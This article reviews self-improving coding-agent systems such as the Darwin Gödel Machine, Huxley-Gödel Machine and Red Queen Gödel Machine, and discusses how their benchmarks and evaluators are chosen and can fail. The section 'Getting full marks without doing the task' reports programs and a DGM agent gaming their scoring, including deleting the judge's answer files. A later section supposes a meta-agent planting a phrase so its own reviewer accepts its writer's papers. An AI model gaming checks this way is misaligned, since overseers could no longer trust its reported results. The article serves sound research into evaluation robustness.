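Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools and handles its answers. Only the program evolves. The first agent was deliberately simple, with a command line and a file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files.

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which starts with this one. To choose a parent, it gives every agent in the archive a weight:

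weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the fraction of tasks the agent has passed and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that passes half its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that passes only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request a user might send to a software project. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code.

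The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. In the main run, only about half of the children could, and the DGM discarded the rest. A working child attempts 50 more tasks, and on the more expensive benchmark the most promising children attempt another 140. The DGM then stores the child and its score in the archive, however low the score, and chooses the next parent.

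The judge here is the benchmark and the fixed program that runs this cycle, neither of which the agents can edit. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to solve each problem by changing the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

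### How much did self-editing contribute?

The best agent passed 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, more than double the first agent's 14.2%. The best agent did seven points worse on the full benchmark than on the smaller set, while the first agent did about equally well on both, so some of the apparent improvement was probably luck or adaptation to the smaller set.

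A human programmer might have suggested many of the successful edits. Some let the agents view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file. One made the agent try again if its solution altered only test files. Others had it produce several solutions and use a language model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

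| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is close to the comparison missing from Lamb's plan, except that its fixed editor is a competent coding agent rather than a source of random edits. This editor achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement didn't require the agents to become better editors. The remaining points suggest that they did become better editors and that this helped.

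The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad edit hampered all later changes, and the agents hardly improved. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much as some Avida populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of eight or ten points on that benchmark are probably not just luck. Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for SWE-bench, where repeating a run is much more expensive.

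### Testing the winners elsewhere

To find out whether the edits were useful in general, the team gave the winners a different language model or moved them to the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Change in the later test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
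| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot was a held-out benchmark for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, yet that agent scored almost as high on it as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. This is the best evidence that the DGM found generally useful ways of working.

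The other winner provides much weaker evidence that the improvements carry over, although Zhang and colleagues cite its results too. With either Claude model, it scored only about one point higher than the first agent. Its edits may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

### Judging a parent by all its descendants

The DGM favors parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good coder will also be good at improving coders. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system that always edits its best agent so far, it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's score therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

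Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define an agent's *clade metaproductivity* as the score to expect from the agent that the search would finally pick from its clade. Nobody can know this in advance, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates it from the results so far:

estimated clade metaproductivity = successes / attempts

with both numbers added up over the agent and all its descendants. Here is an example with two possible parents:

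| | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 of 100 | 50 of 200 | 110 of 300, or 37% |
| Agent B | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 180 of 300, or 60% |

A is the better coder, but its descendants pass only 25% of their tasks, while B's pass 65%. A system that selects agents by their own scores would edit A again, while HGM would probably edit B. HGM extends Lamb's idea of judging parents by their offspring to every later generation. It also uses 300 results instead of 100, which reduces the effect of luck.

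The estimate has limits. A new agent has no descendants, so at first its estimate is just its own score. Averaging can also obscure one excellent descendant among many poor ones. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to higher-scoring agents. For example, if an agent has one child that passes 70% of tasks and another that passes 30%, their pooled result is about 50% when each gets 50 tests. If the better child gets 90 tests and the other gets 10, the pooled result is about 66%, closer to the better child's 70%.

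HGM can do this because it runs one test at a time and decides after each whether to test an existing agent or create a new one. The number of agents it allows grows as N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, which gives about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. HGM can stop testing an agent that fails its first nine tasks, whereas the DGM would finish its fixed set of tests.

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random success rate for each clade from the range its results make plausible, then edits the agent whose clade gets the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its average is low. The draws become less random towards the end of the run.

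### Did the new rule produce better agents?

Wang and colleagues checked the pooled estimate against the score of each agent's best descendant. They left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing that descendant, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing the estimate with its own data. The correlations were 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results counted for more, and 0.51 and 0.87 when every agent counted equally. With equal weighting, the advantage over SICA's 0.44 on SWE-bench is small. Each system's figures also seem to come from its own family tree, so the systems differed in more than the estimate.

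The team then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with up to 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | failed partway | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks is 34 passes and the DGM's 53.3% is 32, so HGM's lead could easily be chance. The time saving is much clearer, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for the slowest, which is unrelated to how HGM picks parents.

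In a longer run, HGM used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in Verified, this agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, with the same model. As usual, the improvement was smaller on new tasks than on those used for selection. The agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent, so Wang and colleagues are right to describe the result as human-level design, but it is not evidence that the agent is better than those designed by people.

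The HGM paper also includes a proof that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. HGM has only a rough estimate of clade metaproductivity, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but doesn't guarantee that HGM's choices are good.

### Changing the way agents edit

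In both systems, the agents' task is to write code, and they also improve themselves by writing code. Agents that write poetry would need a different skill to edit their own code, so writing better poems wouldn't mean they had become better at improving themselves. The DGM also uses fixed instructions for working out what to improve, so the agents can't change that step.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that performs the task and the part that edits agents into one program that can rewrite both. On Polyglot, their system improved about as much as the original DGM, which was designed for coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where the DGM did poorly unless the team customised it. Some agents gave themselves a memory of earlier attempts or a way to track their performance.

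The team then took agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing better agents, and the team attributed nearly all of this benefit to the editing part, based on a control experiment. This is more direct evidence of a transferable skill at self-improvement than the DGM's results, in which coding and editing were hard to separate. But the benchmarks remained fixed, as did the way parents were chosen in the main experiments, and the team write that the results "do not yet establish" unlimited or accelerating improvement.

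*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, without waiting for the next generation.

### Why the highest score may not be the best agent

At the end of a run, the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose one agent has passed 9 of 10 tasks and another has passed 80 of 100. The first has the higher raw score, but ten results are weak evidence about its true success rate.

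A Beta distribution can show how much is still uncertain. If every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then the distribution after testing is

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

Its 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, because there is a 95% chance that the true rate is higher. HGM ranks agents by a low percentile of this kind, and Wang and colleagues chose the 1st, which is even more cautious:

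| Results | Raw score | 5th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | about 0.64 | about 0.53 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | about 0.73 | about 0.69 |

The second agent ranks higher by either percentile, but the first may still be better. A few more tests would be a good way to find out.

The calculation assumes that the tasks attempted so far are typical, which wasn't always true in HGM. Easy tasks finish sooner, so when many tests run at once, an agent's first results come mostly from easy tasks. The team noticed that many agents scored well on their first ten tasks and worse on later ones. The effect had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

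Ranking agents by a low percentile also doesn't help when they have all taken the same number of tests, because it gives the same order as the raw scores. If 20 agents would each pass half of all possible tasks, and each takes 60 tasks with independent luck, the highest score will average about 62%. Retesting the winner on new tasks, as Gupta and colleagues did with their evolved bodies, corrects for this inflation.

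### Getting full marks without doing the task

Some programs have earned perfect scores without solving the problem they were given. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. Its task was to fix a program that sorted lists, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which got full marks because it had no numbers out of order.

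In another project in the same collection, the judge compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted those files, and the judge gave perfect scores because it had nothing left to compare the output with.

These failures need different solutions. The empty list is a fault in the challenge, and testing that the output contains the same numbers as the input would fix it. The deleted files are a failure of isolation, since the program could reach the judge's answers. Storing the files where the program couldn't change them would have prevented this, but better questions wouldn't have. In a side experiment with the DGM, Zhang and colleagues also found an agent that earned a perfect score by interfering with the measurement instead of solving the problem.

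A less obvious gap in the DGM's main experiments is that the model that proposes improvements is given the hidden SWE-bench tests and the results, which an agent can't see while it works on a task. The proposal goes into the next agent's code, so it could in principle pass on answers to tasks that agent will take. The model was instructed to propose general improvements, and the team found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the agents' code and records. The SWE-bench winner's success on Polyglot is better evidence that its gains didn't come from leaked answers, because answers to SWE-bench tasks would be useless there.

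### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

The judge can also be wrong when the agents do nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty problems, about 82 of them, make up at least 16% of it. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

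The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a different function fails. Other tests check for things the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check fixes for three.

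Faulty tasks do damage mainly when some agents pass them, because selection then favours agents that guess the expected name. In the DGM, a faulty task can also misdirect the edits. If an agent fails a task despite a correct solution, the model that reads the record may propose a fix for a weakness the agent doesn't have.

An agent can also produce the expected name because its language model was trained on the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original solutions or exact details of the tasks. One problem requires a setting called "edit_only" that its description doesn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's later release notes. This problem and OpenAI's three other examples of leaked answers are all among the 200 that the DGM used to test its best agents.

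These models are newer than the one the DGM used, so OpenAI's results don't show that the DGM's model had memorised the same problems. All the agents in a DGM run on SWE-bench also use the same model, which has memorised the same material in each case, so comparing them is fairer than comparing different models. An edit to an agent could still raise its score by helping the model recall a memorised solution, but the results on other benchmarks make it unlikely that this explains most of the improvement.

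Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good solution either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers judged many of them not good enough to accept into their projects. Correcting overly strict tests would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Replacing the benchmark partway through a run would mean retesting the archive, and a reliable replacement is hard to find. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark also drawn from real software projects. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after finding faults in roughly 30% of the tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit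 histories.

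## Judges that change while the agents evolve

Even a faultless benchmark eventually stops being useful, because a population that keeps improving will pass every challenge in it. All the agents then get the same score, so the judge has no basis for choosing parents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls a fixed test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

A weak judge can create such a ceiling early. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which programs wrote scientific papers and a fixed language model accepted or rejected them. By the end, the model accepted all 75 papers in the programs' final check, though it agreed with human decisions on only 78% of a set of labelled papers. The programs had probably learned what the model would accept, which is not the same as writing good papers.

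### Scores from different judges

A stricter judge can separate the agents again, but its scores can't be compared with the old judge's. When Iacob and colleagues gave the same 100 machine-written papers to four language-model reviewers, the reviewers accepted 1, 10, 12 and 64 of them.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) explains that a grade combines how often the agent is right with how well the grader can tell. For a judge that accepts or rejects each piece of work, this can be written as

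score = q·s + (1 − q)·f

where q is the share of the agent's work that is good, s is the chance that the judge accepts good work, and f is the chance that it accepts bad work. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of good work and 60% of bad work, while a strict one accepts 70% and 10%. An agent whose work is good 30% of the time scores 0.71 with the lenient judge. A much better agent, whose work is good 80% of the time, scores only 0.58 with the strict one.

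If the same judge scores both agents, their scores differ by (q₁ − q₂)(s − f). Leniency alone does little harm, because the better agent scores higher on average whenever s is larger than f. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), an automatic grader of robot trials gave five control programs higher scores than human reviewers did, but ranked them in the same order. However, the formula assumes that s and f are the same for every agent. A judge that is more lenient toward one agent's bad work than another's can rank them wrongly.

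A common scale like the one Ho and colleagues built for benchmarks could in principle make two judges' scores comparable, but both judges would have to score enough of the same agents.

### Obstacle courses that grew with the walkers

Hillis had already let tests evolve against sorting networks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) did something similar with whole environments in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Their agents were small neural networks, each controlling a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. Obstacle courses could include stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. The researchers counted a course as solved when the walker reached the end with at least 230 points.

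POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent. It trains each agent on its own course, and from time to time it copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and alters the copies, for example with higher stumps or wider gaps. POET keeps a new course only if its starting agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. Below 50 the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy to teach much. POET favors the new courses that differ most from existing ones, and it removes the oldest courses when more than 20 are active.

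POET also tries agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent if another one does better. In one run, the agent on the flat course had learned to move in a crouch. A copy of it was placed on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought it to 349 points. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. In three runs with these transfers switched off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

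The team also tried to solve POET's courses without POET. Agents trained from scratch on five hard courses never scored above 40. They learned to stop in front of a big obstacle, since standing still avoided the penalty for falling. In another control, an agent trained on a single series of gradually harder courses leading to one of POET's, with as much training as POET had used. It often reached targets in the easiest class but not in the two harder classes.

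These comparisons favour POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. They don't show that it could solve a hard course chosen by someone else, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a preset target. However, POET does handle changing challenges carefully. Comparing a score of 240 on rubble with a score of 309 on flat ground reveals little about which agent is better, but POET replaces an agent only after comparing both candidates on the same course. The rule for awarding points also stays the same throughout.

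*Enhanced POET* (2020), the direct successor to POET, says the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many later methods. Some choose environments by regret, the gap between a stronger reference agent's score and the learner's. Regret is almost zero on impossible courses, where both agents fail, and on easy ones, where both succeed. Some systems for language models adjust new tasks to the solver's success rate or build them from its failed attempts. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the programs that act in them, and a separate check must confirm that a maze is solvable.

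Other systems change the scoring as well as the tasks. *DUET* (2026), for example, uses the results of each round to update both a solver and the grader that evaluates it.

### One evaluator per epoch

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, released in June 2026, controls when the scoring may change. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents based on their descendants' pooled results. Each entry in the Red Queen machine's archive is a workspace containing the code for several agents, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the code.

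The researchers call a language-model judge an *evaluator*. They can test a paper reviewer against human decisions to accept or reject existing papers. No such decision exists for a paper that a program has just written, so an evaluator has to score paper-writing programs.

The search runs in *epochs*. During an epoch, a frozen copy of one reviewer scores every writer, while the meta-agents keep producing new reviewers. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the *anchor*, a fixed set of labelled papers. The reviewer with the best result scores the writers in the next epoch, and the old reviewer stays if there is a tie. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

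Each reviewer's score is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution, the same kind of cautious estimate that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to pick its winner. Iacob and colleagues say that a challenger must "statistically" outperform the old reviewer, which is slightly too strong, because the rule compares the two estimates without testing the difference between them. A challenger that got 80 out of 100 right has an estimate of about 0.73 and would replace a reviewer that got 40 out of 50 right, whose estimate is about 0.69, although both are right 80% of the time.

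An example shows why the system must erase the old reviewer's scores. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 54 of writer A's 60 papers. The new reviewer accepts 6 of A's next 20 papers, and 10 of the first 20 by a new writer, B. If the system keeps the old scores, A has 60 acceptances out of 80, or 75%, and stays ahead of B's 50%. Erasing them lowers A's rate to 30% and puts B ahead. The system keeps results that never depended on the old reviewer, such as a reviewer's answers on the labelled papers.

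In a control run without erasure, the rankings before and after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or more, so the new evaluator had little influence. With erasure, the correlation fell well below 1, the value for an unchanged order. It did not recover as new scores came in, so the evaluators seem to have disagreed about some agents. If they had agreed, erasing data would have disturbed the ranking only for a while.

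Agents need new evaluations after their scores are erased, so the system allows judge replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last opportunity comes at 8,192. Even if the judge were replaced at every opportunity, restoring the number of scores each agent lost would take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 evaluations. With an opportunity every 128 evaluations, the limit would be nearly 600,000.

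The theorem behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine assumes fixed scoring, so it applies only within an epoch. It does not guarantee that the agents in the last epoch are better than those in the first.

### Agents and evaluators share a workspace

The meta-agent can edit almost everything in a workspace, including the writer, the reviewer and its own instructions. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, 83% of accepted code edits changed either shared code or both the coder and its reviewer. One edit can therefore both improve an agent and alter the evaluator that may later score it.

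The system keeps the judge separate from the agents by using a fixed scoring harness and data the meta-agent never sees. The harness runs the tests, records the scores and keeps the frozen copies. The meta-agent can study results from training tasks, but not the validation results that determine which agents and evaluators survive. The system also holds out a test set that the search does not use.

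One gap remains because the anchor for reviewers contains only papers by people. A meta-agent could make its writer use a particular phrase and its reviewer accept any paper containing it. If human papers never use the phrase, the reviewer's anchor score wouldn't change, so the reviewer could win the next comparison and then accept everything from its own lineage. This case is hypothetical, but shared code could also produce a milder preference that nobody designed, such as favouring the way related writers organise an argument.

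### Results against a fixed evaluator

The main baseline, HGM-H, searches in a similar way but keeps its evaluator fixed. In a separate experiment on robots, the comparison is between changing and unchanging training tasks:

| Later test | Fixed evaluation | Changing evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort | 75.0% (21 of 28 tasks) | 82.1% (23 of 28 tasks) |
| Polyglot | 69.9% (116 of 166 tasks) | 71.7% (119 of 166 tasks) |
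| Runs that produced jumping robots | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The differences on the two coding benchmarks are only two and three tasks, which could easily be chance. On DeepSWE, the lead shrinks to one task when the language model reasons for longer. At that setting, the same model with a standard set of tools passes 83.0% on average, compared with 85.7% for the evolved coder.

The saving in computation on Polyglot is more convincing. The system passed the baseline's score with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). A reviewer can assess a piece of code with one question to the model, whereas testing a coder takes many steps. On DeepSWE, however, the search used 587 million tokens before producing its best coder, compared with 429 million for the baseline.

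It is also doubtful that better evaluation produced the DeepSWE coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80% of the code changes that failed the tests. The best coder appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, so the reviewers could hardly have guided the search towards it. Edits that changed the reviewer and coder together may have helped more. For example, the first edit in the winning lineage rewrote the reviewer and gave the coder a new way to work through a task's requirements.

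The last reviewer was harsh but much more useful than its predecessors. On 337 changes that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 47% of those that passed the tests and 19% of those that failed, while the earlier reviewers had accepted 89% and 85%. The gap between the two acceptance rates, s − f, grew from 0.04 to 0.28. A reviewer that rejects half the good work can therefore rank coders far better than one that accepts nearly everything.

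In the robot experiment, agents wrote reward formulas, and a fixed program used each formula to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robots had to walk. In half the runs, the researchers added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. They then asked the best agent from each run for formulas that would make the robot jump, a task no agent had practised.

Agents from all five runs with obstacles succeeded, compared with three of the five without. If the obstacles made no difference and two of the ten runs were bound to fail, both failures would fall in the group without obstacles 22% of the time, so the result is mild evidence for varying the challenges. It isn't evidence about evolving the evaluator, because the researchers set the schedule in advance and a fixed program did the scoring.

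### Judges that are kinder to machine-written papers

The baseline reviewer accepted 45% of a held-out set of human-written papers. It accepted 64% of the baseline writer's papers (1.42 times the rate for human-written papers) and 86% of those by the Red Queen system's best writer (1.91 times).

These ratios alone don't prove bias, because the machine-written papers might have been better. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by having language models write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers. The models predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the predicted improvements were no larger than those in the matching human papers. Language-model reviewers gave the machine-written papers higher scores, but human reviewers did not prefer them.

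Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a different explanation for apparent favouritism towards machine-assisted papers in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who had help from a language model scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and machine-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra boost for machine-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality, because assisted reviews were kinder to weak papers in general and more of the machine-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by a language model were even worse at separating strong papers from weak ones.

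Both problems matter to a breeder, because favouritism gives some writers an unfair advantage and leniency towards weak papers reduces s − f for all of them. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that changing a paper's wording can alter a language model's review even when the research stays the same, so selection could also reward a writer for finding the right phrases.

The Red Queen system tries to correct the imbalance between epochs. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that the old one accepted go into a pool. From then on, reviewers also earn credit for rejecting papers in this pool:

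score = ½ × accuracy on good human papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = ½, the same as one that accepts everything, so blanket rejection gives no advantage.

The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of the human papers and 29 to 31% of those by the system's own writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer and 84% for the system's reviewer before the change. If the 100 test papers were half good and half bad, as the researchers intended, the earlier reviewer accepted 38 good papers and 4 bad ones, while the new one accepted 31 good papers and 1 bad one. The main drawback of the correction was therefore that the reviewer rejected more good human papers.

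Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human experts rated the machine-written ones. The rule counts any acceptance from the pool as false, so it would penalize a reviewer for accepting a good machine-written paper. The new reviewer also accepted 10% of the baseline writer's papers, far below the human rate.

### When the judges on the panel are related to the agents

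To compare finished writers, the researchers used a panel of four reviewers, who on average accepted 40.5% of papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by the baseline writer. One of the four was the system's own reviewer. Without it, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the advantage doesn't depend on its vote. These results are good evidence that the writer had become better at satisfying several language models, but we don't know what human readers would think.

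The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. Each program attempted 20 olympiad problems, and three graders marked every proof out of 7. One grader came from the Red Queen system. Leaving it out changes the picture:

| Prover | Mean mark, all graders | Mean mark, without the system's own grader | Full marks, all graders | Full marks, without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
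| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% | 42.5% |

Averaged over all three graders, the Red Queen prover scored 0.60 marks higher than the fixed-evaluator baseline, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the three marks for each proof as independent. The Red Queen prover also earned full marks less often than the hand-built prover. It earned them more often than the baseline only because its own system's grader gave full marks to 60% of its proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 40% and 45%.

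Evolved graders don't clearly need changing evaluators either. In another experiment, the full system's grader matched human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs. In a control, the grader evolved along with the prover, but the evaluator guiding the search stayed fixed. That grader matched human grades on 65.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Keeping one reference test unchanged

A different system, described in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), gives stronger evidence for the anchor. It evolved a metric together with the skills of the agents the metric scored. The metric was made of small detectors, each of which detected a particular fault, and it had to agree with ten reference items and with a consensus on unlabelled work. The researchers also checked it against a second reference set that the metric never used.

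They tested the system on programming, database queries and report writing. Agents using it improved 88 to 110% as much as the same agents did with correct answers or the best available scoring guide. If correct answers would raise a score from 50 to 60, for example, an 88% improvement by this measure would raise it to 58.8.

Safeguards based on a small set of reference items kept the metric useful. When Zhang and colleagues removed these safeguards, the metric collapsed into a detector that carried no information. In the report task, the agents also learned to exploit the scoring guide. It took an independent judge outside the loop to find the exploit, and adding one detector fixed it.

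Comparing each new evaluator only with the previous one would be much riskier. Suppose every evaluator accepts or rejects each item and disagrees with its predecessor on a random 5% of them. After n replacements, its expected agreement with the original is

(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / 2

which is 67% after ten replacements, although each step looked 95% faithful. If every evaluator has to match the same labelled items, these small changes can't accumulate unnoticed, at least on work like that in the anchor.

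An anchor used to choose evaluators is still part of the search. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of programs that look for trading strategies, warns that any statistic inside a search loop can become a target for optimisation. Even without deliberate exploitation, the best of many evaluators on 100 papers will score well partly by luck. The judge therefore also needs a held-out reference test that never affects which agents or evaluators survive. This test should include challenges well beyond the first generation's ability, since otherwise later agents will reach its maximum score.

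Such a test lets the judge compare distant generations. Saving some early agents also makes this possible, because the newest evaluator can score them alongside the new ones.

A fixed test can't represent kinds of work that didn't exist when people labelled it. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, an informal account of their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) accept that the anchor limits what their evaluators can learn. They want to add other objectives and keep the anchor as a safeguard against drift. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends collecting new human judgments of current submissions in every evaluation cycle.

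The old test can measure progress, and the new labels can show whether the current evaluator still identifies good work. For the paper reviewers, even 50 human ratings of machine-written papers at the later checkpoints would help show whether accepting these papers at the human rate was too strict or too lenient.
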